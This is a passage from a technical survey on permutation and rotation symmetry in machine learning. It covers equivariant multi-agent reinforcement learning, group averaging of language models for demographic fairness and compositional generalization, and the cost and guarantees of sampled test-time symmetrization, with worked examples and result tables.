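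The team tested it on four tasks in a simulated world of moving particles, with 3 to 200 agents. The agents had to cover landmarks, chase prey, push a ball, or cover landmarks in a mixed team of fast and slow agents. The baselines were MADDPG, a standard method with an ordinary critic, and MADDPG with the order of the agents shuffled during training. The table gives the average reward for covering landmarks over five training runs, where values closer to zero are better.

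| Agents | Ordinary critic | Ordinary critic, shuffled training | Invariant critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −363 | −362 | −356 |
| 6 | −3,943 | −4,025 | −3,383 |
| 15 | −6,490 | −6,280 | −1,999 |
| 30 | −20,722 | −21,205 | −11,363 |
| 100 | −128,100 | −128,024 | −71,495 |
| 200 | −502,349 | −509,963 | −436,215 |

With three agents there are only six orderings, and the gain is not statistically significant (p = 0.19). At 200 agents it is only just significant (p = 0.048). For team sizes in between, the gain is large, and shuffling the training data achieves almost none of it. Liu and colleagues summarize the improvement as 15% to 50% across all tasks, which isn't quite right, because their results for eight agents in the mixed team list the same figures for the ordinary and the invariant critic. This may be a copying error.

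The mixed team needs an extra input, because swapping a fast agent with a slow one changes the situation. Liu and colleagues give each agent a learned label for its group. The critic's value then stays the same when two agents in the same group are swapped, but it can change when the agents come from different groups.

The guarantee covers only the critic, which the agents no longer need after training. Their policies, which choose their actions, are ordinary networks with no guarantee about order.

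### Policies whose actions refer to other agents

Some policies need both invariance and equivariance. In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a benchmark of small video game battles, each unit observes a list of allies and enemies. It then scores its possible actions, which include moving in four directions and attacking enemy 1, enemy 2 and so on. If we list the enemies in a different order, the movement scores should stay the same and the attack scores should be reordered to match.

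Hao, Hao and colleagues (2023) point out in *Boosting Multiagent Reinforcement Learning via Permutation Invariant and Permutation Equivariant Networks* that making only the input layer invariant makes every output invariant, including the attack scores, so "attack enemy 2" would get the same score whichever enemy is second on the list. They therefore give the output layer the list again. A small network generates a weight matrix from each enemy's features, and multiplying the unit's internal state by that matrix gives the score for attacking that enemy, so the score depends on the enemy and not on its place in the list. The input layer similarly multiplies each entity's features by a matrix generated from those features, then adds the results.

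They added these layers to QMIX, a leading method for the benchmark, and tested it in eight difficult scenarios, such as 5 units against 6 and 27 against 30. The new version won every test battle in almost all of the scenarios, which they say no method had done before. In a comparison on four scenarios, shuffling the input during training made QMIX collapse in three. The versions with a Deep Sets or graph network did worse than plain QMIX, even though they were invariant. In a further test, the Deep Sets version did better than plain QMIX once they gave it their equivariant output layer, so the wrong symmetry in the output was probably a large part of its problem.

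Hao and colleagues attribute the rest of the gap to the function φ that Deep Sets shares among all elements, and cite Wagstaff and colleagues. I think the citation is a mistake, because the theorem concerns the width of the sum, not the sharing of φ. The new input layer also sums one shared function over the entities, so it is a Deep Sets network with a more flexible φ. The experiments do support the weaker claim that a single matrix was too simple a φ for these battles.

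### When the whole environment rotates

Agents with positions in space have other symmetries besides exchange. If we rotate a grid of traffic lights by 90 degrees, the best plan rotates too. The upper-left light now has the lower-left light's situation, turned by 90 degrees. Rotating each light's view without also moving the views between lights produces a different traffic situation.

*Multi-Agent MDP Homomorphic Networks* (van der Pol, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2021) splits a global rotation into a permutation of the agents and a rotation of what each one observes. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of acting step by step for reward.) Neighboring agents exchange messages that depend on their relative position. If the functions that compute and combine these messages are equivariant to quarter turns, the whole team's behavior is too, even though each agent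 uses only local information.

The team tested this on two tasks. In one, three or four drones had to trap a poacher on a grid by placing one drone above the poacher and another beside it. In the other, four traffic lights had to reduce waiting times. They compared the equivariant network with a similar message-passing network without the rotation symmetry, and with two versions of that network trained on rotated copies of the data. The equivariant network learned good policies from fewer interactions than the baselines on both tasks, over 15 and 20 training runs. Augmentation helped only slightly with the traffic lights. Each layer of the equivariant network stores a copy of its features for every group element, which is manageable for four rotations but, as van der Pol and colleagues note, infeasible for very large groups.

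Later work extends these symmetries to more of the system. *E(3)-Equivariant Actor-Critic Methods for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) covers rotations, reflections and shifts in three-dimensional space. McClellan, Haghani and colleagues use equivariant graph networks in *Boosting Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning via Equivariance*. Lin and Lee (2024) obtain invariant and equivariant policies with graph attention in *HGAP*. *Centralized Permutation Equivariant Policy for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes a centralized policy permutation equivariant.

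In methods like QMIX, a mixing network combines the agents' values into one value for the team. *SPECTra* (2025) makes this network invariant to the order of the agents. A second network generates the mixing weights from the state, in the same order as the agents. For example, if two agents have the values 3 and 1 and the weights 2 and 5, the weighted sum is 3 × 2 + 1 × 5 = 11. When the agents trade places, their weights do too, and the sum is still 11.

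### Why identical agents get identical actions

Equivariance can also prevent a team from doing its task. Suppose g leaves the input x unchanged, so that gx = x. Then

f(x) = f(gx) = g f(x),

so g leaves the output unchanged as well. In the terms of the first section, the stabilizer of the input is contained in the stabilizer of the output. *Equivariant Symmetry Breaking Sets* (2024) concludes that no equivariant function can fit an example whose output is less symmetric than its input.

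When two agents have identical observations, g is the swap, and their actions must be equal. The two-weight layer with λ = 2 and γ = 1 turns (4, 4) into (16, 16). Changing the weights, adding layers or training longer would not make the two outputs differ. This problem does not affect invariant outputs, such as a critic's estimate, because the group leaves them unchanged.

This can matter in the drone task when one drone is just west of the poacher and another is just east. A half turn around the poacher swaps the drones and leaves the scene unchanged. If a deterministic equivariant policy moves the western drone east, it must therefore move the eastern drone west. Both drones then head for the poacher's cell, which the rules don't allow. If both stay put, neither is above the poacher.

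The output can even be more symmetric than the input requires. Suppose a rotation-equivariant network receives three identical points at the corners of an equilateral triangle centered on the origin, and outputs a single arrow in the same plane. A turn by 120 degrees leaves the triangle unchanged, so it must also leave the arrow unchanged, which is only possible if the arrow has length zero. A zero arrow is the same after every rotation, so the network has lost the triangle's orientation. A feature of frequency 3 could keep the orientation, since a turn by 120 degrees leaves such a feature unchanged. *Reducing Symmetry Increase in Equivariant Neural Networks* (Lin, Cen and colleagues, 2026) proves that the structure of the feature space sets a lower limit on this extra symmetry, and gives an algorithm for computing the limit and guidelines for choosing features.

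### Identifiers, noise and sampling

Lawrence, Xie and Smidt describe two views of symmetry breaking in their section of *Artificial Intelligence for Science in Quantum, Atomistic, and Continuum Systems* (2023). Either the input lacks information that the task needs, or several less symmetric outputs are equally good. If one drone has a nearly empty battery that the network can't observe, adding the battery level to the input fixes this and keeps the full guarantee, since the two drones are no longer identical. If the drones really are the same, either one may move, and the network only needs some way to choose.

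A simple way to break the symmetry between agents is to give each one an identifier, such as the numbers 1 and 2. A deterministic policy can then learn that agent 1 moves first. The network is still equivariant if we permute observations and identifiers together, so the order in which a program lists the agents doesn't matter. But if the two agents swap situations and keep their numbers, the policy may choose different actions in the same situations. Liu and colleagues instead label groups of agents, which gives up the symmetry only between groups.

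Another way is to give each agent a random number ε as an extra input. If the network is equivariant in both inputs together, then f(gx, gε) = g f(x, ε). Reordering independent random numbers does not change their distribution, so reordering the agents reorders the distribution of outputs in the same way. The guarantee now applies to the probabilities of actions, and two runs on the same input can produce different actions. Fixing the random number for each position in the list would make runs repeatable, but the numbers would then identify positions, so the order of the list could affect the result again.

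The network can also output an equivariant distribution over actions and sample from it. The policies of van der Pol and colleagues output probabilities, so two drones in equivalent positions can take different actions. But if each drone independently moves with probability p, the chance that exactly one moves is 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half. To be sure that exactly one moves, the team has to sample a joint action from a distribution that gives probability one half to "west moves, east stays" and one half to the reverse. This distribution is exactly equivariant, and every sample from it breaks the tie. To sample from it, the drones need shared randomness or a message between them before they act.

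## What does averaging over word swaps guarantee about a language model?

Group averaging treats a trained model as a black box, so it avoids training an equivariant network from scratch. The designer only has to specify how the group acts on the input text and the output probabilities. For text, the simplest group swaps words such as "he" and "she".

### The closest equivariant model is an average

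Let M be a trained model and G a finite group. Basu and colleagues look for the equivariant model M_G whose outputs are closest to those of M on a whole orbit. They minimize

Σ_g ‖M(gx) − M_G(gx)‖²

over all models that satisfy M_G(gx) = g M_G(x). They call their method equi-tuning.

The constraint allows us to replace M_G(gx) with g M_G(x). Suppose that g doesn't change the length of a vector, which is true if it only reorders the entries. Applying g⁻¹ inside the norm then changes nothing, so each term equals ‖g⁻¹M(gx) − M_G(x)‖². The only unknown left is the single vector M_G(x), and the point with the smallest total squared distance to several points is their mean. This gives

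M_G(x) = (1/|G|) Σ_g g⁻¹ M(gx),

where |G| is the number of group elements.

We still have to check that this model is equivariant. For the input hx, the formula gives the mean of g⁻¹M(ghx) over all g. Let k = gh, so that g⁻¹ = hk⁻¹. As g runs through the group, so does k, and the mean becomes

(1/|G|) Σ_k h k⁻¹ M(kx) = h M_G(x).

The last step takes h out of the sum, which is allowed because h acts linearly.

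For probabilities, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is a more natural measure than squared distance. It is the extra error in log-probability from predicting with one distribution when another is correct. Among all distributions, the mean also has the smallest average divergence from the copies g⁻¹M(gx).

### A group that swaps "he" and "she"

Basu and colleagues build a word-swap group from lists of equality words, such as [man, woman], [he, she] and [king, queen]. All other words in the vocabulary are neutral. With two demographic groups, the transformation g swaps the words in each pair and leaves neutral words unchanged, so "he is playing chess" becomes "she is playing chess". With d demographic groups, each list has d words, and g replaces each word with the next one on its list and the last word with the first. Repeating this shift d times restores the text, so the word-swap group has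 d elements. The transformation also moves the output probabilities of the listed words in the same way.

A language model is fair in their sense if, for every context X₁, continuation X₂ and group element g,

P(gX₂ | gX₁) = P(X₂ | X₁).

For example, if the lists pair "dad" with "mom", then "dad" must be as likely after "he is a" as "mom" is after "she is a".

EquiLM is a language model whose next-word probabilities are averaged over word swaps. Because the average is equivariant, the probability of the next word stays the same when a word swap g transforms both the context and that word. The probability of a whole continuation is a product of next-word probabilities, so it also stays the same, and the fairness condition holds for text of any length.

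Here is an example with invented numbers. Two contexts differ only in that one contains "he" and the other "she".

| Next word | "he" context, original | "she" context, original | "he" context, averaged | "she" context, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| nurse | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| he | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.015 |
| she | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.015 | 0.19 |

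"Doctor" and "nurse" are neutral, so their new probabilities are the means over the two contexts. For "he" in the "he" context, the model swaps the context, then undoes the swap on the output. It averages the 0.20 for "he" after "he" with the 0.18 for "she" after "she" to get 0.19. The averaged model can still keep track of a character's gender, since "he" remains much more likely than "she" in the "he" context.

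If a context contains only neutral words, the swap leaves it unchanged, so it must also leave the output probabilities unchanged. Identical agents had to receive identical actions in the last section for the same reason. For example, "he" and "she" have exactly the same probability after "The surgeon said that".

Ties cause a problem for a program that always picks the most likely word. *Equivariant Transduction through Invariant Alignment* (White and Cotterell, 2022) proves that if a model meets the fairness condition, swapping words in the input makes the same swap in its most likely output, provided there is only one most likely output. If "he" and "she" tie and the program settles ties by vocabulary order, it will write the same pronoun for every surgeon. Sampling from the probabilities avoids this.

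### Why a third word list weakens the guarantee

Sorting a whole vocabulary into equality words and neutral words is difficult, so Basu and colleagues offer a relaxed version, R-EquiLM, with a third list of general words that the group does not act on. These words stay unchanged in the input, and in the output they keep the probability the original model gives them in the original context. All other words get the averaged probability.

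For gender, the relaxed version swaps only "man" and "woman", and treats "he", "she", "his", "her" and "him" as general, because forcing a swap on the pronouns might disturb the coreference relations a trained model has learned, which link each pronoun to the noun it refers to.

Suppose the original numbers in the table came from contexts with "man" and "woman" instead, and that "he" and "she" are now general words. "Doctor" still gets 0.20 in both contexts, but "he" keeps its 0.20 after "man" and "she" keeps its 0.18 after "woman". The probability of a continuation is the product of its words' probabilities, so one general word can make the two products differ. The guarantee now covers only the next word, and only if that word is not general.

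Even this weaker guarantee is slightly inexact in practice. If the remaining words in the example are neutral, the probabilities add up to 1.005 after "man" and 0.995 after "woman". Rescaling them to add up to 1 before sampling gives "doctor" a probability of 0.199 after "man" and 0.201 after "woman".

### What the tests on GPT-2 found

Basu and colleagues applied both versions to GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, without further training. They compared three pairs of groups: men and women, Black and White people, and gay and straight people. The models continued five prompts about respect, such as "The man was known for", and five about occupation, such as "The man worked as". They generated 100 continuations of up to 15 tokens for each prompt, giving 500 texts per group and task. A classifier labeled each text's regard, meaning its attitude toward the group, as positive, neutral, negative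 or other. Its labels match those of human raters about 80% of the time.

Plain GPT-2 showed clear gaps in regard between the groups, and both averaged versions reduced them. The small gap that remained for EquiGPT2, the fully averaged version, came from the classifier. With the same random seeds, EquiGPT2 generated identical texts for gay and straight men apart from the swapped word. In three of the five pairs the paper prints, the classifier gave the two texts different labels, and each time the text about the gay man got the worse one.

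The prompts differ only in a listed word, so the theorem already implies that EquiGPT2 treats the groups equally in this test. The experiment is more informative about the relaxed version, which has no guarantee for whole sentences but still reduced the gaps. We can't infer from either result how the models behave when a prompt reveals a person's group in some other way.

Basu and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is low when a model gives high probability to the words of real text. On Wikitext-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, plain GPT-2 scored 23.85, the relaxed gender version 23.86 and the full gender version 24.82. On the larger Wikitext-103, the scores were 28.26, 28.27 and 29.59. Swapping the words for race or sexual orientation changed the scores by at most 0.01. The full gender version is 4% to 5% worse than plain GPT-2, though Basu and colleagues call all of these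 changes negligible. Perplexity is an average over all words, and few words in an encyclopedia are gendered, so the loss on sentences about people is probably larger.

These results come from the smallest version of GPT-2, which came out in 2019. The proof applies to any language model, but it remains unclear how much text quality a current model would lose.

### Recurrent networks that treat "jump" like "run"

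Word swaps can also help a network generalize. SCAN is a benchmark in which a model translates commands into actions, such as "walk and jump twice" into WALK JUMP JUMP. In the add-jump test, the training data contain "jump" only on its own, while other verbs appear in many combinations. The model must translate new commands such as "jump twice". In the around-right test, the training data contain "around left" but never "around right".

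In experiments by Basu and colleagues, an ordinary LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, had 99.1% accuracy on validation data, so it had learned the commands it was trained on, but it got 0.0% of the add-jump test right. A network that is equivariant to swapping "jump" and "run" in the input together with JUMP and RUN in the output must translate "jump twice" correctly if it translates "run twice" correctly.

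Gordon, Lopez-Paz and colleagues built recurrent networks with this property in *Permutation Equivariant Models for Compositional Generalization in Language* (2020). They had to define how swapping two words changes the hidden features, and their solution resembles the rotated filters from the section on equivariant layers. The network represents each word with one row of numbers per group element. If the group contains only the identity and the swap of "jump" and "run", the rows for "jump" are ω(jump) followed by ω(run), and the rows for "run" are the same vectors in the opposite order. Both rows for "twice" are ω(twice), because the swap doesn't change this word. Swapping "jump" and "run" in a command therefore swaps the two rows at every position.

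The later layers keep this pattern. To compute each row of the new hidden state, the network applies one set of weights to the corresponding row of its inputs and a second set to the other row. Both rows share these two sets, so swapping the input rows swaps the rows of the hidden state at every time step. To score JUMP, the last layer multiplies the first row by a vector ρ(JUMP) and the second row by ρ(RUN), then adds the two products. To score RUN, it exchanges the two vectors, so swapping the rows swaps the two scores.

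Basu and colleagues trained such a network, the G-LSTM, for 200,000 steps, and it reached 98.3% on the add-jump test. They also took an ordinary LSTM that had already trained for 200,000 steps, averaged it over the same swap and trained it for another 10,000 steps. The resulting model, EquiLSTM, reached 97.9%, so averaging made up for the missing symmetry. Results for other recurrent networks were less consistent. An averaged GRU (a simpler relative of the LSTM) reached 81.1% on the same test, against 99.8% for its equivariant counterpart. All of these networks had a single layer of 64 units, and all scores are means over three training runs.

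Applying the same word swap throughout a sentence may not relate all commands of the same form. White and Cotterell use the cyclic shift of four verbs, which links "walk after run" to only 4 of the 16 commands of that form. Their network first replaces each word with its class, such as "verb", and uses only the classes to decide which input word each output word translates. A separate equivariant part then translates each word. As this matching becomes more certain during training, all 16 commands come to have the same probability.

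The network reached 100% on both tests. On a third SCAN test, which requires longer outputs than those in training, it reached 28.5%, and the network of Gordon and colleagues reached 15.9%. Swapping words does not change the length of a command, so the symmetry does not connect short commands to long ones. A different model with an added memory reached 100% on all of these tests.

### Choosing the better copy

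The extra training hides a weakness of averaging. Basu, Katdare and colleagues (2023) tested the averaged LSTM without that training in *Efficient Equivariant Transfer Learning from Pretrained Models*. Add-jump accuracy was only 7.1%, and accuracy on the validation data fell from 99.1% to 62.5%. The LSTM translates "run twice" correctly but not "jump twice", so for either command the average combines one good prediction with one bad one.

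They first tried selecting one copy instead of averaging, a method they call equizero. It runs the model on every transformed input, scores each output with a loss function, keeps the output with the lowest loss, and undoes the transformation. For SCAN, the loss is the negative of the highest probability in the output, so equizero keeps the copy on which the model is most confident.

The table gives the test accuracy of these LSTMs in percent.

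| Model | Add-jump | Around-right |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LSTM | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Averaged, no extra training | 7.1 | 28.2 |
| Equizero, no extra training | 75.2 | 81.7 |
| Averaged, 10,000 extra steps | 97.9 | 95.7 |
| Equizero, 10,000 extra steps | 97.9 | 92.5 |
| G-LSTM, equivariant layers | 98.3 | 89.6 |

Equizero helps most when there is no time to train further. Its advantage disappears with more training, because choosing a minimum is not differentiable, so training has to rely on approximate gradients.

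The second method, λ-equitune, computes a weighted average,

M_G(x) = Σ_g λ(gx) g⁻¹M(gx) / Σ_g λ(gx),

where a small network learns the positive weights λ. The weight depends only on the transformed input gx, so replacing x with hx merely reorders the terms, and the earlier proof still works. Equal weights give the plain average, and putting all the weight on the copy with the lowest loss gives equizero. Basu, Katdare and colleagues tested λ-equitune on image classification and a small regression task, but not on language. With ordinary image classifiers, for which they found no good loss function, equizero did worse than plain averaging and λ-equitune did better.

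For GPT-2, they adapted equizero to raise regard as well as equalize it. The model continues each version of the prompt by five tokens, the regard classifier scores the results, and the version with the best score becomes the new context for both groups. The resulting texts had more positive regard than those of plain or averaged GPT-2, with little difference between groups. They found that plain averaging spreads the negative texts about one group over the other groups. The example with invented numbers shows the same effect, since both contexts get values between the two originals. Equal treatment can therefore mean worse treatment for the group that the original model favored. However, some equizero texts make little sense, such as one about a man known for "doing more good with himself".

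Equizero's guarantee also has a gap, because its proof assumes that a single copy has the lowest loss. After a neutral context such as "The surgeon said that", the swapped context is identical to the original, so the losses are equal. A program that breaks ties by keeping the untransformed copy returns the original model's output, including any preference for "he". Plain averaging and λ-equitune don't have this problem, because they give both copies equal weight here.

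### Where word swaps go wrong

A swap must have an inverse. English uses "her" where the masculine forms are "his" and "him", so if g turned both into "her", it could not be undone. Basu and colleagues therefore leave such words out of the full version's equality lists. But if "he" and "she" are on a list and "her" is not, the swap turns "She lost her keys" into "He lost her keys". The averaged model then mixes in predictions for a sentence about someone else's keys, and the guarantee does not cover the intended pair, "She lost her keys" and "He lost his keys". A grammar program could distinguish the two uses of "her" in the input, but in the output the model gives "her" a single probability, and whether it is possessive depends on words the model has not yet generated.

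Language models usually predict tokens, which can be parts of words. If a model stores "waiter" as one token and "waitress" as the two tokens "wait" and "ress", then "waitress" has no single token probability to exchange with that of "waiter". A designer can leave the pair off the swap lists or define the swap on complete replies, which requires averaging the probabilities of whole replies and is harder than averaging one token at a time.

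Listed words can also have several meanings. The full version for sexual orientation swaps only "gay" and "straight", so it must give both words the same probability after a neutral context such as "To reach the station, keep going". The race version likewise turns "White House" into "Black House". Such words are rare in Wikipedia articles, which may explain why the perplexity hardly changed.

Some facts depend on the attribute itself. If "pregnant" is neutral, an averaged model must give it the same probability after "he is" as after "she is". Likewise, because "Marie Curie" consists of neutral words, the model must give "he" and "she" equal probability in a sentence about her that has no listed words. Making "pregnant" a general word would let the model keep the difference it learned, but the sentence-level guarantee would be lost. A later section calculates how much error is unavoidable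 when the correct answer differs within an orbit.

With three or more demographic groups, the cyclic shift also misses some comparisons. For the ordered list "Christian", "Muslim", "Jewish", the shift links "the Christian and the Muslim" to "the Muslim and the Jewish" and "the Jewish and the Christian", but never to "the Muslim and the Christian". A model can meet the fairness condition and still treat two people differently when they trade places in a story. Using all six orderings of the list fixes this but doubles the number of model runs from three to six. Covering gender and race together requires as many runs as the product of the two group sizes. *Efficient Model-Agnostic Multi-Group Equivariant Networks* (2023) notes that earlier work on fine-tuning pretrained models for SCAN-like tasks used only small symmetry groups, and extends the benchmark to a group of size eight.

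The guarantee's biggest limitation is that it covers only differences that come from listed words. If two job applications differ only in "he" and "she", averaging makes every neutral sentence in the reply equally likely for both, which also rules out differences in tone. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which career advice from language models differed across demographic groups in hedging, politeness and negative wording. But if one application is from "Emily" and the other from "James", and neither name is on a list, the two texts lie in different orbits and the model may treat them differently. A hobby or a dialect can reveal a person's group in the same way. Adding names to the lists would require pairing them, and swapping the names of real people would make true sentences false.

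Researchers can look for such differences in the replies. *Equitable Intelligence in Practice* (2026), an audit of open language models that answer library questions, trains classifiers to guess a library user's group from the reply. If a classifier does better than chance, a second statistical model identifies the words that revealed the group. *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* (2025) compares replies claim by claim and tests whether they differ more between groups than within a group. Both methods can detect differences that no word list covers, but only on the prompts the researchers choose.

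## What does exact averaging cost, and what does sampling guarantee?

Averaging over the swap of "he" and "she" takes two forward passes (evaluations of the network on one input). Larger groups require many more. Four answer options have 24 orderings, five have 120 and ten have 3,628,800. A text that mentions m attributes with two possible values each has 2ᵐ versions, so ten attributes require 1,024 passes. A 20-node graph has 20! numberings of its nodes, about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. At a thousand passes per second, averaging over all of them would take about 77 million years.

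Generating text multiplies this computation, because a language model makes a forward pass for every token it writes. To average next-token probabilities, a program has to keep every version of the text, average across them before each token, and add the chosen token to all of them. A 500-token reply averaged over 24 orderings takes 12,000 passes instead of 500. Running the versions in parallel can shorten the wait, but it doesn't reduce the computation. Alternatively, the model can write a complete answer for each version, and the program can combine only the final answers. This takes about as much computation, and it works only if the final answers are easy to compare, such as letters or numbers.

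Some passes are redundant. If a prompt contains no listed word, the swap leaves it unchanged, so one pass is enough and the program only has to average the output. In general, the number of different passes is the size of the input's orbit, which equals |G| divided by the size of the stabilizer. This saves no passes with ten different options, since all their orderings are different texts.

### Adding group sizes instead of multiplying them

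Baltaji, Basu and Varshney give a cheaper way to cover several attributes at once in *Efficient Model-Agnostic Multi-Group Equivariant Networks*. Suppose one group swaps two genders and another cycles through three religions. Full averaging takes 2 × 3 = 6 passes. The cheaper model adds two parts:

- It sets the gender words to a standard choice, say male, averages the model over the three religions, and then averages the output over the gender swap.
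- It sets the religion words to a standard choice, say Christian, averages the model over the two genders, and then averages the output over the religions.

Averaging an output takes no further passes, so the total is 3 + 2 = 5. The reduction is small here, but two groups of ten elements need 20 passes instead of 100. For N groups, the paper gives the number of passes as the sum of the group sizes in one place and as N times that sum in another. Ten binary attributes would then take 20 or 200 passes instead of 1,024.

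The result is exactly equivariant if the groups act in a fixed order and their effects on the output don't depend on order. Swaps on separate word lists meet both conditions. The method makes the model less expressive, as Baltaji and colleagues acknowledge. In the example, the model never receives a text about a Muslim woman or a Jewish woman, because each part replaces one of the two attributes with the standard choice. Its predictions about these women come from texts about men and about Christian women, so anything the original model learned specifically about Muslim women or Jewish women has no effect.

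The construction also needs a group that splits into smaller groups. The orderings of 20 nodes split in the required way only if one part contains half of all the orderings, so the saving would be at most a factor of two.

### Why averaging over rotations covers only rotations

A common shortcut for four options is to average over the four rotations of the list, which shift every option by the same number of places, with options that pass the end returning to the front. Each option then appears once in each position, but its neighbors never change if we treat the list as a circle.

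For example, let f multiply the first two of four numbers. On the rotations of (1, 2, 3, 4), f gives 2, 6, 12 and 4, and the mean is 6. On the rotations of (2, 1, 3, 4), f gives 2, 3, 12 and 8, and the mean is 6.25. The average over rotations therefore depends on the order of the numbers in the original list. The mean over all 24 orderings is about 5.83 for both lists.

An average over only the four rotations of a list of four numbers is invariant to rotations, but the proof doesn't extend to other reorderings. Replacing the input x with kx changes each transformation h in the average to hk. If k is a rotation, hk is also a rotation, so the average has the same terms in a different order. If k swaps the first two numbers, hk is never a rotation, so the average runs over four other orderings.

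For some functions, averaging over rotations gives the same result as averaging over all orderings. If f is 2x₁ + x₂, the four rotations of either starting list give a mean of 7.5, which is also the mean over all 24 orderings. Averaging over rotations would likewise remove the position preference of a model that scores each option by adding a content term and a position term. But if a model tends to miss the correct option when that option directly follows a tempting wrong one, averaging over rotations barely helps.

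In *Achieving Approximate Symmetry Is Exponentially Easier than Exact Symmetry*, Tahmasebi and Weber (2025) study averages that use the same transformations and weights for every input. They prove that if such an average is exactly invariant for every function in a sufficiently rich class, it must use all |G| transformations with equal weights. For orderings of four numbers, the class is rich enough once it contains all polynomials up to degree 9. A designer who knows nothing about a network's internals therefore can't skip any of the 24 orderings. Frames, covered in a later section, avoid this limit by letting the transformations depend on the input.

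The same paper shows that approximate invariance takes much less computation, because the number of transformations needed grows with the logarithm of |G| instead of with |G| itself.

### Why asking the same question again is not a substitute

Developers often run a language model several times on one prompt and take a majority vote, a method called self-consistency. Tahmasebi and Weber (2026) prove in *Test-Time Symmetrization* that no number of these runs can replace running the model on rewritten versions of the prompt.

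Two hypothetical models answer a question with four options, including "heat" and "light". In the printed order, both models choose "heat" half the time and "light" half the time. In the other 23 orders, the first model always chooses "heat" and the second always chooses "light". Averaging over all 24 orders gives "heat" a probability of about 0.98 for the first model and "light" the same probability for the second.

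A program that uses only the printed order gets the same coin-flip distribution of answers from both models, however many it draws, so its output also has the same distribution in both cases. If the two models are equally likely, it finds the averaged answer at most half the time. Using the reasoning behind each answer, or deciding adaptively when to stop, doesn't help, because the two models can be chosen to match in everything they produce on the printed order.

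This is a worst case, and a model that ignores the order of options would lose nothing. The theorem also concerns agreement with the average over all rewritings, and that average may be wrong.

### How many random rewritings are enough?

Sampled symmetrization averages over a random list S of transformations instead of the whole group. For one question, let F(g) be the model's vector of answer probabilities on version g of the prompt, and let F̄ be the mean of F over the group. If the prompt arrives in version h, the program computes

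A(h) = (1/|S|) Σ F(sh), summing over the transformations s in S.

Tahmasebi and Weber draw the members of S independently and uniformly. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

RMS(A − F̄) ≤ (8/3) · √( ln(|G|/δ) / |S| ) · RMS(F − F̄).

RMS is the root mean square over all versions h in which the prompt could arrive, so it measures the typical size of the error. The last factor is the typical error of a single run. A relative error of 0.5 means the sampled average is typically half as far from the full average as a single run. The logarithm is natural because the proof uses an exponential tail bound.

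The same set S works for every model, every question and every rule that turns the model's output into numbers, such as a majority vote over several answers or an average of scores. So a developer could draw S once and reuse it when the model changes.

The bound depends on the group size because it covers all functions at once. For one model and one question chosen in advance, the expected squared error is exactly 1/|S| times that of a single run, whatever the size of the group. The proof of the general bound treats each transformation as a |G| × |G| matrix and applies a tail bound for averages of random matrices. The failure probability in that tail bound contains the factor |G|, which becomes the logarithm in the final bound.

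The table gives the number of rewritings that guarantees a relative error of 0.5 with δ = 0.01. The third column uses the theorem as stated, and the fourth uses the inequality one step earlier in the proof, before the constants are simplified.

| Group | Exact averaging | Theorem as stated | Earlier step of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders of 4 options | 24 | 221 | 79 |
| Orders of 5 options | 120 | 267 | 94 |
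| 10 binary attributes | 1,024 | 328 | 114 |
| Orders of 10 options | 3,628,800 | 561 | 190 |
| Numberings of 20 nodes | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 1,335 | 445 |

With four options, the bound is useless, because exact invariance takes only 24 passes and the theorem requires 221 to halve the error. For the 20-node graph, where exact averaging is impossible, sampling is feasible but takes a lot of compute.

The logarithm can't be removed for all groups. Suppose a prompt contains three statements, each of which can be written as "A is taller than B" or "B is shorter than A", giving eight versions. Let S contain two rewritings, one that rephrases statements 1 and 2 and one that rephrases statements 2 and 3. Now take a model that outputs +1 if the number of "shorter" statements is even and −1 if it is odd. Neither rewriting changes whether that number is even or odd, so the sampled average equals the output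 of a single run, +1 or −1, while the full average is 0. With n statements, any set of fewer than n rewritings fails in this way for some model, and n is the base-2 logarithm of the group size.

Orderings seem easier. Tahmasebi and Weber computed the exact worst-case error for orderings of three to seven items and found that it hardly changed with the number of items.

### Three different guarantees

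Full averaging gives exact invariance, but averaging over a fixed random sample doesn't. Suppose the sample S contains the identity and the rotation by one place, and the function again multiplies the first two numbers. Starting from (1, 2, 3, 4), the program averages 2 and 6 and gets 4. Starting from (2, 3, 4, 1), it averages 6 and 12 and gets 9. The results differ because the same two transformations produce a different pair of lists from each starting point.

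Drawing a new sample for every query gives every version of an input the same distribution of outputs, because applying a uniformly random transformation to any version produces a uniformly random version. Two queries can still return different answers. Sorting the input before applying a fixed S would make the result exactly invariant, but a single pass on the sorted input is already invariant. The section on canonicalization discusses this approach.

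The theorem for sampled symmetrization guarantees a small error on average over starting versions, but not for each one. Suppose S contains 16 renumberings of a 20-node graph, and a model answers "yes" only on the 16 versions that S reaches from one particular numbering. The full average is almost entirely "no", but if the prompt arrives in that numbering, all 16 runs return "yes". This is consistent with the theorem because one bad starting version among 2.4 × 10¹⁸ barely affects the mean. An attacker who knows S and can choose the numbering may be able to find such a version, so a fixed public sample is a weak defense against manipulation.

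The 2025 paper by Tahmasebi and Weber defines a strong form of approximate symmetry, which limits the effect of every transformation, not just the average over transformations. Requiring this raises the squared error by only a factor of four. The definition still averages over inputs, so it isn't a worst-case guarantee either.

A small error in the scores can also change the answer, for example when the full average gives two options 0.51 and 0.49. Tahmasebi and Weber bound the error rate of the sampled answer by a sum of three terms: the error rate of the full average, the share of questions on which its two best scores are close, and a sampling term proportional to ln(|G|/δ)/|S|. Sampling more rewritings reduces only the sampling term.

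### What happened in the tests

Tahmasebi and Weber first measured how quickly the sampled average approaches the full one. They asked Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, questions about graphs with 8 to 32 nodes and estimated the full average from 64 other rewritings. The relative error was between 0.9 and 1.1 times 1/√|S| for every graph size. About four rewritings therefore brought it down to one half, while the theorem requires more than a thousand at 20 nodes. Elementary statistics predicts the 1/√|S| rate for any fixed model, so the experiment doesn't test the logarithm in the theorem.

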